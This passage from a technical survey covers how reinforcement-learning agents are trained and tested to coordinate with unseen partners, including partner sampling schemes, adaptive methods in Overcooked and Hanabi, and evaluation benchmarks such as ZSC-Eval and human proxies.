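Uniform sampling gives each of the n partners 1/n of the practice, so a convention gets more practice when more partners in the population follow it. If nine partners make onion soup and one makes tomato soup, tomato soup gets a tenth of the practice. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) instead groups partners by how well they score with each other. It picks a group at random and then a partner within it, so tomato soup would get half the practice. This assumes that a new partner is equally likely to follow any convention. A designer rarely has evidence for that, but sampling partners uniformly is just as arbitrary.

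Maximising an average can also mean neglecting a difficult partner. Suppose the ego agent could become either a fast cook who relies on the partner to bring plates, or an all-rounder who does a bit of everything. With three partners, they deliver these numbers of soups:

| Policy | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cook | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
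| All-rounder | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Uniform sampling favours the fast cook, while worst-case training, which maximises the lowest J(a, bᵢ), favours the all-rounder. A designer can also choose a compromise between the two by training the agent with partner 3 more often. If partner 3 appears in a share w of the episodes and the other two split the rest, the fast cook averages 10 − 9w soups and the all-rounder averages 6, so the all-rounder has the higher average once w exceeds 4/9.

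MEP does this automatically. It ranks partners by how well the ego agent currently does with them and samples the difficult ones more often, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a smooth approximation to maximising the minimum return. If the shares were proportional to rank, the hardest of three partners would get half the episodes, enough to favour the all-rounder in the example. *PopGen* (2026), whose partners are programs, uses the same rule. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) also favours partners the agent cooperates poorly with, but mixes in self-play, for instance once for every three samples of a difficult partner.

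A low score doesn't show whether a partner requires more skill from the agent or whether no agent could score well with it. Suppose partner 3 is so clumsy that no agent could deliver more than 2 soups with it. The fast cook delivers 1 and the all-rounder delivers 2. Worst-case training still picks the all-rounder, which delivers one more soup than the fast cook with partner 3 but eight fewer across the other partners.

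Regret avoids this problem by measuring the shortfall from the best response, as ROTATE also does. If 10 soups is the best possible with partners 1 and 2, the fast cook's largest regret is 1 and the all-rounder's is 4, so minimising the largest regret picks the fast cook. Wang, Cui and colleagues point out that for a fixed mix of partners, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. Using regret instead of return therefore changes the outcome only when training concentrates on the worst cases. It also takes more work, because the best response to every partner has to be found or estimated.

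Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compared these objectives in a cooking game. In their version of worst-case training, the mix of partners shifts towards difficult ones while the ego agent learns. They used ten background policies for training and ten others for testing. The average scores over two kitchens were:

| Training objective | Training partners, average | Training partners, worst | Unseen partners, average | Unseen partners, worst |
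|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 210 | 97 | 151 | 34 |
| Worst-case return | 267 | 225 | 196 | 66 |
| Worst-case regret | 232 | 144 | 172 | 65 |

Worst-case training achieved a higher average score with the training partners than uniform sampling did, even though uniform sampling is meant to maximise that average. Uniform training must therefore have stopped short of its optimum. Practice with difficult partners probably helped the agent learn the game, so the result reflects learning speed as much as the choice of objective.

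In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, where Villin and colleagues could calculate everything exactly, a better worst score came with a lower average. With the training partners, the uniform policy averaged 8.54 points and scored 2 at worst, while the worst-case policy averaged 7.69 and scored 3 at worst. The worst-case mix had come to consist of a partner that always defected, so the policy never learned how to play with a cooperative one. In the cooking game, 5% of the sampling stayed random, which gives some protection against this problem.

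Worst-case training also comes with a guarantee for unseen partners who act almost exactly like a training partner. Like the earlier bound for nearly identical policies, it is weak in long games. Over 400 steps of Overcooked, if an unseen partner's action probabilities differ from a training partner's by a total of 0.001, the guarantee still allows the ego agent's scores with the two to differ by 1,600 points, far more than a typical score.

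### When partners need opposite responses

No sampling scheme can make up for an ego agent that can't tell its partners apart. Suppose the players repeat the two-lever game for ten rounds, and half of the partners always pull left while the other half always pull right. A policy without memory of earlier rounds averages only 5 points, whichever lever it chooses. Changing the mix of partners just makes it choose the more common type's lever. A policy with memory can guess in the first round and then copy the partner, for an average of 9.5. The first-round guess loses half a point on average, so a good adaptive agent can still score below a specialist that knows its partner from the start.

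An agent with memory may not learn to use it. In the 16-round guessing game that Ni and colleagues use, Bob earns 1 point for naming Alice's number, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and can pass for 0. If Alice uses a different letter for each number and all numbers are equally likely, a Bob with perfect memory can average about 13 points by passing until he knows enough of her code. But early in training, before Bob can use his memory, a guess loses half a point on average. Passing every time is then the better policy, although it scores 0 with every Alice.

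Ni and colleagues call such a policy a static generalist and argue that training easily produces one, because real adaptation requires several strategies as well as memory. In their experiment, a single best response did about as well as their own method when the pool of Alices was small, but fell behind as the pool grew. An agent that doesn't learn to adapt can therefore miss some of the benefit of a more varied population.

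### Choosing among specialists

The simplest way to provide memory is a recurrent policy, a neural network that carries a list of numbers hₜ from one step to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁),

where oₜ is the latest observation and aₜ₋₁ is the agent's previous action. The next action depends on hₜ. Team reward alone has to teach the network what to remember about its partner, so it can fall into the static trap.

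Ni and colleagues' alternative, Theory of Mind-based Best Response Selection (TBS), trains several specialists and a separate system for choosing between them. It first measures the similarity of two training pairs A and B as

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)].

If both pairs score 200 on their own and the two mixed pairs score 180 and 160, their similarity is 0.85. TBS sorts the pairs into groups by similarity and trains one best response for each group. It also trains a network for each group to predict a partner's next meaningful action, such as taking an onion from the pile, and a general network on all the groups. During play, TBS picks the group whose network's predictions have stayed closest to the general network's, and uses that group's best response. It starts with a random best response and can switch at every step.

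This is zero-shot coordination, since all adaptation happens within the scored episode. Ni and colleagues trained with ten partners and tested with ten others in seven Overcooked kitchens. TBS matched or beat a single best response in six kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they couldn't. In Counter Circuit, increasing the pool from 5 partners to 75 helped TBS more than it helped the single best response, though both improved. The test partners came from the same training method as the training partners, with different random rewards, so the groups probably covered them fairly well. Performance generally improved when TBS used more of the partner's history. That makes sense for partners with a fixed strategy, but old evidence could mislead the agent if the partner changed strategy.

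*Efficient Teammate Adaptation with Language-assisted Progressive Intention Alignment* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) addresses the early part of the episode, when the agent knows too little to choose a specialist. The agent starts with a neutral policy that can work with any partner, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each intention the partner might have. It switches to a specialist once its uncertainty falls below a threshold. The method is also zero-shot. In Overcooked it scored 43.9, compared with 39.1 for the best alternative. A clear verbal description of the partner's intention raised the score to 49.2, and a vague one raised it to 45.4.

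### A code for the partner's strategy

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, in which the ego agent uses one policy that receives the partner's type as an input. One network compresses recorded trajectories into a short numerical code for the partner's strategy, and another uses the code and the current observation to predict the partner's next actions. TALENTS groups similar codes into K types. Because the second network can generate actions, it also controls the training partners, and the ego agent learns to respond to each type.

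With a new partner, TALENTS gives every type c a weight w_c and updates the weights after each of the partner's actions:

w̃_c ∝ w_c · P_c(action)^η, then w_c = (1 − α)w̃_c + α/K.

P_c(action) is the probability that type c would take the action the partner just took, and η controls how much each action changes the weights. The second step gives every type a small share of the total weight, so no type's weight drops to nearly zero. Suppose there are two types, η is 1, and each action is four times as likely under the partner's current type as under the other. If the partner behaves as type 1 for 50 steps and then switches, an agent without the second step needs another 50 steps to get back to even odds, while an agent that uses it with α = 0.01 needs only four.

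Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner halfway through an episode. A version without the second step didn't recognise the new partner and earned less reward in the second half. They also say that with a novel partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. This claim is too strong, because the update rule's guarantee covers how well it predicts the partner's actions, not the team's score.

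TALENTS is zero-shot as well. Li and colleagues compared it with a plain best response and with GAMMA, which doesn't tell the ego agent its partner's type. The kitchens had two recipes and time limits on orders. These are the average scores with 12 unseen partners, when all three methods trained on partners with varied private preferences:

| Kitchen | Plain best response | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|
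| Open | 470 | 574 | 842 |
| Hallway | 454 | 513 | 643 |
| Ring | 640 | 388 | 648 |
| Forced Coordination | 79 | 48 | 57 |

The test partners, like the training partners, had varied private preferences. In Ring, this close match seems to have made partner inference almost unnecessary. When the training partners came from FCP instead, TALENTS scored 596 in Ring and the plain best response scored 289.

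In Forced Coordination, TALENTS performed worse than the plain best response with all three populations tested. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak partners, with whom the agent rarely earned any reward. Like MEP, TALENTS samples difficult partners more often, so low scores with weak partners led to even more practice with them. The three-partner example showed the same problem with hopeless partners, and sampling by regret might have reduced it here.

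In an online study with 119 people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives. Participants also rated it higher than the plain best response on trust and on how smoothly the team worked.

### Learning from past episodes

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) let the agent use complete earlier episodes with the same partner. Their Coordination Transformer, a network of the kind used in language models, receives past episodes and the current state, and predicts the action that a best response to the partner would take. It is trained on recorded games between partners with private preferences and policies trained as best responses to those partners. After each game with a new partner, the latest episode is added to the input, so the agent can change its behaviour while the network stays the same. This is few-shot coordination, because the agent needs several episodes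 to adapt.

Scores rose over the first ten episodes in most kitchens, but changed little in those where each cook could work alone. In a Coordination Ring kitchen with several recipes, CooT averaged 49 points over 50 episodes per partner, compared with 32 for the best version of HSP or MEP. A policy that imitated expert games without adapting to the partner scored 24, which is good evidence that the history helps. But in the standard Forced Coordination kitchen, CooT scored 58, slightly below the 61 of the best HSP version. These comparisons favour CooT somewhat, since it could learn from dozens of episodes with the same partner while HSP and MEP had fixed strategies.

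The evidence from tests with people is weaker. Twelve participants averaged 54 points with CooT and 49 with the best MEP version, a difference smaller than the reported margins of error. Most preferred CooT in direct comparisons, but some complained that it blocked their way or picked up plates too early.

### Partners out of sight

In October 2026, Yang, Jeong and colleagues presented PIP in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. It is designed for kitchens where each cook sees only a 7-by-7 square around itself and so can't learn much from a partner outside it. PIP changes both the partners and the ego agent. A network given everything either cook can see first learns codes that tell strategies apart. A second network learns to produce similar codes from one cook's view, which makes the generated partners more varied. The ego agent has a separate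 memory that learns to predict where the partner is and what it will do next. Training corrects these predictions against the partner's actual position and next action, which the ego agent never receives as input.

Yang and colleagues tested PIP zero-shot with 12 unseen partners in four kitchens. It scored 249 in Open and 126 in Ring, while the best alternatives scored 166 and 77. The comparison didn't include TALENTS, although the kitchens came from the same game. In Open, the version without PIP's additions scored 163. Better partner generation alone raised this to 182, and the two predictions alone raised it to 183. Both together added 86 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains, so inference seems to help more when the training partners are more distinct.

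Disabling the predictions hurt performance most with partners who spent the most time out of sight, which supports the proposed explanation. Sixty-six people also played with PIP, GAMMA and a related method called GOAT. They scored highest with PIP and ranked it first most often.

Forced Coordination was again the exception. PIP scored 25.4 points there and the next-best method scored 24.0, a difference well within the margins of error. TALENTS and CooT didn't beat the best simpler method in their versions of this kitchen either. This fits the earlier evidence that identifying a partner's strategy matters less where roles are strict.

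### Partners who adapt too

The training partners in these methods aren't designed to adapt to the ego agent, but people do adapt to their teammates. Two agents that each adapt well to a fixed partner can fail when paired with each other. In the repeated lever game, the best response to fixed partners is to copy the partner's last move. If two copiers start on different levers, they swap levers after every round and never match. Training two adaptive agents together could solve the problem for that pair, but they could also learn a convention that other partners don't share.

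In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) train the partners before the ego agent instead of training both at once. They start with fixed level-0 policies, each committed to one way of doing the task. Level-1 partners learn to adapt to several of these policies and then stop learning. The level-2 ego agent trains with these partners. In a kitchen with three possible salads, each needing ingredients from both cooks, the level-1 partners learned to wait until the other cook's choice was clear, and the level-2 agent learned to commit first.

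With eight unseen adaptive partners, the level-2 agent succeeded in 90% of episodes, compared with 57.5% for the next-best method, a generalist. Its lowest success rate with any partner was 60%, while the generalist failed every time with one partner. Each round had five episodes with the same partner, so this was not a strict zero-shot test. With 25 episodes per round, the reported average was 93.5%, although the per-partner figures average 98%. The other methods often switched back and forth between recipes, much like the copiers in the lever game.

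*NestRL*, the full paper by Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), adds a study with 25 people, in which the nested agent achieved higher task success and seemed more responsive to participants. It also proves that private signals can't emerge under certain assumptions, one of which is that a single policy can work perfectly with every lower-level partner. That is impossible in the lever game, because no first move matches both a partner who pulls left and one who pulls right. The assumption is more realistic in a kitchen where a cook can wait and watch without losing much. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may not adapt through the kind of reasoning that the levels represent.

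An agent that has learned to lead may also have trouble with a partner that can't follow. ConventionPlay deals with this by giving each adaptive training partner a limited set of conventions, so the ego agent has to find the best convention its partner can follow. Suppose a partner is pulling a lever worth 0.6 points, another lever is worth 1, and 20 rounds remain. Copying the partner earns 12 points. The agent could instead pull the better lever once. If the partner follows from the next round, the total is 19, and if it doesn't, the agent can go back to copying and still earn 11.4. Trying is worthwhile if more than about 8% of partners would follow, but an agent trained only with fixed partners would never learn to try.

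Sriraman and colleagues found that their agent was better than FCP, CoMeDi and a method based on k-level reasoning at finding the best convention its partner could follow. All their experiments used two-player games in which the players could swap places, so it is unclear how well this kind of probing would work in a heterogeneous team.

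## How to test coordination with unseen partners

How well an ego agent does with unseen partners can depend on who those partners are. For example, FCP beat MEP in one set of Overcooked tests and lost to it in two others. Researchers use six kinds of test partner, listed here from the weakest test to the strongest: the agent's own training partners, agents from other runs of the same algorithm, agents trained by other algorithms, partners built specially for testing, models of human players, and real people.

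### Self-play and cross-play between seeds

A high self-play score shows only that an agent can play the game when its partner behaves as expected. Self-play testing is still useful for ruling out agents that would fail with any partner.

Hu and colleagues described cross-play between seeds as an easy-to-run proxy for whether a training method might work with people. A high score shows that separate runs produce compatible agents, but not why. In the lever game, a program written to always pull left would get a perfect score but fail with half of all self-play agents.

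An average score can also hide large differences between pairs. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) describes agents that fell into clusters in a hint-guessing game. They scored almost as well with partners from their own cluster as in self-play, but close to zero with agents outside it. Ten such agents in two equal clusters would average about 44% of their self-play score when paired with each other, although no pair would score close to that.

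### What the designers may agree on

The rules of zero-shot coordination leave open what counts as agreeing on a training method. Hu and colleagues assumed that designers share a learning algorithm but have no common labels for the game's states, actions and observations. Treutlein and colleagues turned this assumption into a precise problem, the label-free coordination game:

1. Each designer receives a copy of the game in which the players, states, actions and observations have random new numbers.
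2. Each designer runs a learning algorithm on that copy, which produces a policy for every role.
3. Each designer keeps the policy for one role. After translation back to the original numbering, these policies play an episode together.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm with the highest expected score when every designer uses it. Always pulling lever 1 no longer works, because lever 1 in one copy may be lever 2 in another.

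Treutlein and colleagues showed that several policies can tie for the best Other-Play score and still coordinate poorly when paired, so Other-Play is not the best possible algorithm here, contrary to an informal argument by Hu and colleagues. Their example is a game with two levers and two rounds. Players earn 1 point for matching and lose 1 for failing to match, and after the first round each player sees what the other did.

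Nothing distinguishes the levers in the first round, so both players choose at random and match half the time. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. The first round averages 0 points, as does the second after a mismatch. Two repeaters therefore average ½ × 1 = ½ point in total, and so do two switchers. But a repeater and a switcher always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first, so they average −½ point.

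Other-Play can't break the tie between repeating and switching, because each relabelling applies to the whole episode. Swapping the names of the levers changes which lever the players pull, but not whether they pull the same one twice. In experiments, separate runs learned the two policies about equally often, which implies an average cross-play score of about 0 when ½ was possible. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this, rather than imperfect training, may explain the 8-point gap between basic Other-Play's self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi.

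They fixed the algorithm with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several Other-Play policies, scores each one with a shared function, and keeps the highest-scoring policy. Their function was a neural network with random weights, identical for every designer, that scored game histories independently of labels. They proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal for the label-free problem. In practice, choosing among up to 32 policies brought cross-play performance close to the optimum.

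This success exposes a flaw in the problem itself. Sharing a random network is as arbitrary as agreeing to pull left, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out such agreements. The two-round game at least has a natural tie-breaker, since repeating what worked is simpler than switching. Another game from Treutlein and colleagues has none. Its players have different jobs in the last round, which lets Other-Play make one particular player switch levers after an early mismatch, but nothing about the job makes that player the obvious one to switch. The researchers would prefer both players to choose at random again, but this scores lower, so no optimal algorithm for the label-free problem would learn it.

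They propose that designers share only high-level ideas, not random seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, so this rule has no formal version yet.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, came closer to testing it. They made 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each to play Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi. After they dropped the 11 versions with poor self-play, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Cross-play between seeds was therefore a fair substitute for cross-play between versions, at least for this algorithm in this game. Independent teams might differ more, because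 a single team is likely to interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way in every version.

### Partners from other algorithms

An unseen partner may have been trained with a different algorithm. Lucas and Allen (2022) therefore measured inter-algorithm cross-play in *Any-Play*, which is an agent's average score with agents from all the other algorithms in a pool. A good score shows that the agent's success doesn't depend on its partner having learned in the same way.

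They also introduced a training method, Any-Play. At the start of each game, one player receives a random number z, which tells it which style of play to use. Its partner tries to infer z from what it observes, o. Both players then earn

R + λ log q(z | o),

where R is the game's reward, q(z | o) is the probability that the partner assigns to the correct number, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. The first player learns to play in recognisably different ways, and the partner learns to work with all of them. Only the partner takes part in the tests.

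Lucas and Allen paired 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms and had each pair play 2,500 games. Most of the algorithms were variants of the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the self-play method Hu and colleagues used for their twelve-agent groups. Some variants also trained agents to predict whether a card is playable. Off-Belief Learning, a separate method, trains agents as if all earlier moves had been random, which discourages private codes and leads every run to the same policy.

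| Method | Self-play | Other seeds | Other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| SAD, prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| SAD, Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 |
| SAD, prediction task, Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| SAD, Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| SAD, prediction task, Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |

Off-Belief Learning agents scored as well with partners trained from different seeds as they did in self-play, but they had the worst score of all nine algorithms with partners trained with other algorithms. Any-Play with the prediction task had the best score with other algorithms, but it was still 6 points below its score between seeds. Adding Other-Play to the prediction task improved scores between seeds but not with other algorithms.

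Across the nine algorithms, Lucas and Allen found a correlation of only 0.24 between the two kinds of cross-play score. Excluding Off-Belief Learning raises it to 0.95. Cross-play between seeds therefore predicted the other score well for most of these methods, but very poorly for Off-Belief Learning, whose runs all converge on one policy. The 0.95 probably overstates how well cross-play between seeds predicts the other score, because six of the remaining eight algorithms build on SAD and mostly played with closely related algorithms.

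Scores depend on which agents are in the pool, so scores from different pools are not comparable. Only five of the 128 agents were trained with Off-Belief Learning, so they differed from most of their partners, which were SAD variants. In the pool that *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) used, Off-Belief Learning worked better with the paper's new agent than the other older methods did.

TrajeDi was not part of Lucas and Allen's comparison. They note that its Hanabi test used modified rules to keep the computation manageable.

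### Partners built for the test

Researchers can build varied test partners and keep them out of training, instead of borrowing whatever agents exist. Cui and colleagues released their ADVERSITY agents for this purpose in Hanabi. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a procedure for doing this in Overcooked and a small football game.

It starts by training up to 194 candidate partners. Like HSP's partners, each candidate has private weights that reward particular events, and here that reward is added to the game's own. Each candidate has at most three non-zero weights, none above 20 in absolute value. The teammate that trains alongside each candidate becomes its approximate best response. It then removes candidates that can't deliver a single soup with their best response.

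Many of the remaining candidates work best with similar teammates, so ZSC-Eval selects partners by best-response diversity. It counts how often each event happens when a candidate plays with its best response, and stores the counts as a vector θᵢ. For a set of candidates, best-response diversity is the determinant of the matrix whose entries are θᵢ · θⱼ. With two candidates and vectors scaled to length 1, this is 1 − c², where c = θ₁ · θ₂ is the similarity between the vectors. The diversity is 0 if the vectors are identical, 0.36 if their similarity is 0.8, and 1 if they have no events in common. ZSC-Eval samples many subsets, favouring those with larger determinants, and keeps the one with the largest. It then adds an earlier copy of each selected partner that scores about half as much with the best response.

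Event counts can miss some conventions. Two cooks who circle the kitchen in opposite directions may pick up and deliver the same things, yet they need teammates who circle in different directions.

The score itself, best-response proximity, compares the ego agent with each partner's best response. For ego agent a and partner bᵢ, the ratio is

J(a, bᵢ) / J(best response to bᵢ, bᵢ).

ZSC-Eval then takes the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the ratios and averages the rest. Suppose there are four test partners:

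| Partner | Best response's return | Ego agent's return | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |

Dropping the highest and lowest scores, 0.90 and 0.10, and averaging the other two gives a proximity score of (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70. The average return is 87.5. If the return with partner 3 fell from 40 to 20, the average return would fall only slightly, to 82.5, but the proximity score would fall to 0.50. Dividing each return by the best response's return stops skilled partners from dominating the result.

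The interquartile mean has a serious drawback, which is that it can hide a failure with one partner. If the ego agent earned nothing with partner 4, its score would still be 0.70, so a designer who cares about the worst case needs to see the lowest ratios too. The score also depends on how well the best responses were trained. If 100 points are possible with a partner but its supposed best response earns only 80, an ego agent that earns 60 gets a ratio of 0.75 instead of 0.60.

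### A ranking and its faults

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared self-play with six other methods, including COLE, which keeps adding agents to its population to address its current failures to cooperate, and E3T, whose training partner mixes the ego agent's policy with random moves. They tested all seven methods in nine Overcooked kitchens with three population sizes, which gives 27 rankings. In the football game, three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper.

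| Method | First places out of 27 | Average rank | Football proximity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 13 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| MEP | 8 | 2.4 | 0.78 |
| FCP | 1 | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| TrajeDi | 2 | 3.9 | 0.81 |
| COLE | 2 | 4.6 | 0.75 |
| E3T | 1 | 4.6 | 0.66 |
| Self-play | 0 | 6.5 | 0.20 |

HSP and MEP clearly led in Overcooked. The methods did worse there with the more skilled half of the test partners, and larger training populations helped less with those partners. In football, the confidence intervals of the top five methods overlap, so the only safe conclusion is that self-play did far worse than the rest.

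Four faults are common in comparisons like this, and all of them affect this one to some degree:

- The test partners may come from the method under test, or from something close to it. ZSC-Eval's test partners closely resemble HSP's training partners, which probably helped HSP to first place. It also came first with real people in one of two kitchens, so this resemblance is unlikely to explain its whole lead.
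- The game may need little coordination. Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages barely separated the methods, and self-play did well in both. Differences grew when Wang, Zhang and colleagues added several recipes or a narrow corridor. Increasing the population size made a clear difference only in the kitchens with several recipes.
- There may be too few seeds. ZSC-Eval used five in Overcooked and three in football, and *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* used three per method. In the two-lever game, three self-play runs all settle on the same lever a quarter of the time, which would make self-play look perfect. With eight runs, the chance is 1 in 128. Pairing every seed with every other doesn't solve this, because the pairs aren't independent. In one of Wolski and colleagues' versions, three of the eight seeds were weak, and three seeds take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairs. They therefore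 used each seed in only one pairing per version when calculating margins of error.
- A baseline may share only its name with the original method. The TrajeDi in this table first trained a varied population and then trained an ego agent with it, whereas the original trains both at once. ZSC-Eval's E3T lacks the original's partner model, and its COLE ranks partners by reward instead of using Shapley values.

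### Models of human players

Carroll and colleagues built the human models that most Overcooked studies use. They recruited people online to play with each other and discarded unfinished and very low-scoring games, which left 12 to 17 games for each of the five kitchens. They split the games in half and trained a small neural network on each half to predict a player's next action from 64 features, such as the distance to the nearest onion. This technique is called behaviour cloning. One model serves as a training partner, and the other, called the human proxy, is used only for testing.

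A good score with the proxy is evidence that an agent can cope with some human habits, such as using both pots or walking round the kitchen in either direction. But the proxy is a crude imitation. It sometimes got stuck repeating an action, so Carroll and colleagues made it move at random after three steps in one place. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, pairs of these models scored well below the average human pair. Such a weak partner leaves little room for ego agents' scores to differ, and this weakness may be why no method scored above 30 with a human imitation in Xue and colleagues' Forced Coordination tests.

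The proxy also has no memory and never adapts. To test whether this matters, Carroll and colleagues had 60 people play with their agents. Agents trained with a human model again did better overall than those trained by self-play or in a population, but their lead was smaller than with the proxy. They were ahead in three of the five kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Carroll and colleagues think people learned to work around the self-play agents' rigid habits, for instance by staying out of a corner that the agent kept walking through. If so, tests with the proxy exaggerate how badly self-play agents do with people.

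Researchers still rely on these recordings. In November 2026, Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained their test proxies on five games per kitchen, except in Forced Coordination, where they used three.

Hanabi now has much better models of human players. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained models by behaviour cloning on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi site. They then improved the models through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the human-like policy. Without the penalty, self-play would probably replace human habits with private codes. The resulting proxies use the history of the current game, so they can react when a partner's moves don't fit the usual conventions.

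Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train against them. Researchers register an experiment in advance and get 1,000 test games. This prevents overfitting to the test, but it doesn't make the players more representative. Everyone in the dataset follows one community's conventions, known as H-group. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that these conventions allow many different styles, but a high score would not show that an agent can play with people who are new to the game.

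### Real people

Only tests with people can directly show that an agent works with people, and the result applies only to the kind of people who took part. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports a Hanabi experiment in which two AI agents scored higher overall than human experts when playing with a range of strangers. Random usernames and artificial delays hid which players were machines. But the experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, were clearly better partners for other experts, so a study that recruited only experts would have reached the opposite conclusion. Each group played few games, so the margins of error were large.

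People also change as they play. If each person plays with several agents, differences between people matter less, but habits learned with one agent can carry over to the next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore randomised the order in which 145 people played with seven agents in two kitchens. Carroll and colleagues gave each person only one agent, which prevents this carry-over but makes the comparison noisier.

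Wang, Zhang and colleagues used their human scores to check the cheaper tests. They ranked five methods by their scores with people, then calculated how well the ranking from each cheaper test agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
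| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because every test put self-play last, and a ranking that did only that and ordered the other four methods at random would average 0.50. ZSC-Eval and the human proxy produced the same ranking in Coordination Ring, so the evidence that ZSC-Eval predicts human results better than a human proxy comes from only one kitchen.

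## What it means to assume that every training task stays available

Almost every method described so far lets the ego agent return to earlier training partners whenever this would help. In *Multi-agent Continual Coordination via Progressive Task Contextualization*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that TrajeDi and MAZE assume constant access to all training tasks. Most cooperative reinforcement learning shares this assumption, which they consider unrealistic for physical agents because these can attend to only one task at a time. Their method, MACPro, trains a team on tasks that arrive one after another.

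Both "task" and "access" can mean several things in this objection. In TrajeDi and MAZE, the tasks are partners. In MACPro, they are new food positions, new prey or new armies, and all the team's members learn together. Access could mean playing with a partner again, returning to a kitchen, or keeping a recording of what happened there.

### Three kinds of access

A designer with access to a partner's policy can make the partner play again as often as training requires. Some designers can do only this, while others can also calculate the probability of each of the partner's actions or change the partner through further training.

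Access to an environment means the designer can start new episodes in it. If the environment is a kitchen, the designer needs either the kitchen itself or a simulator of it.

Access to past experience means having stored trajectories, with the observations, actions and rewards from earlier episodes.

A designer can easily have one kind of access without the others. If a household robot's owner moves house, the robot keeps its partner but loses access to the old kitchen. If a lodger moves out, the robot still has the kitchen but can no longer work with that partner. Recordings could remain available in either case.

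A designer who still has the partner and the environment can produce as much new experience as training needs. Recordings are a weaker substitute because they show only how the partner responded to what the robot did then. If the robot has since learned to pass plates across the counter, the recordings don't show whether the lodger would take them. The designer could train a model of the lodger on the recordings, as Carroll and colleagues did for Overcooked players, but the model would be least reliable in situations the recordings don't cover.

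Yuan and colleagues' rules allow some access to earlier tasks. The agents can't train on an earlier task again, but MACPro stores a few trajectories from earlier tasks and uses them to identify similar tasks. The agents are also tested on every earlier task. This rule is essential to the problem, because forgetting a task does no harm if the agents never face it again.

### What each training loop needs

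TrajeDi, FCP and MAZE all reuse partners, but they need different things from them:

| Method | Partners it must be able to play with | Needs their action probabilities | Trains them further |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | All n, until training ends | Yes, for every sampled trajectory | Yes |
| FCP | Any of 96 frozen copies | No | No |
| MAZE | Five current partners and up to 20 archived ones | For the current five | Yes, if selected |

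TrajeDi depends most heavily on access to every partner, because the loss that Lupu and colleagues define involves all n partners at once. If one partner becomes unavailable, recordings still show what it did in its own episodes, but the diversity term also requires the probability that it would have taken the actions in the other partners' new episodes. In a population of two, losing one partner removes the diversity term, because the divergence of a single policy is always zero.

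FCP is less demanding. Its partners train separately, so they don't have to exist at the same time. Strouse and colleagues saved a copy of each partner every 10 million steps and kept three of the 100 copies from each run. The ego agent then trained for a billion steps, with every kept copy equally likely to be its partner in each episode. The copies only had to choose actions. In principle, another company could supply an FCP partner as a sealed program, as long as the program could play thousands of episodes.

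Losing part of an FCP pool before the ego agent starts training might not matter much. When the ego agent played with an imitation of human players, the pair delivered 8.4 soups per episode if the training pool came from 4 self-play runs, 10.2 with 16 runs, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. Halving the pool from 32 runs to 16 lowered the score by 0.4 soups, about one standard deviation. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so many of them could probably replace each other with little loss. A partner with a rare convention would be harder to replace. These figures don't show what happens if a partner disappears after the ego agent has learned to work with it.

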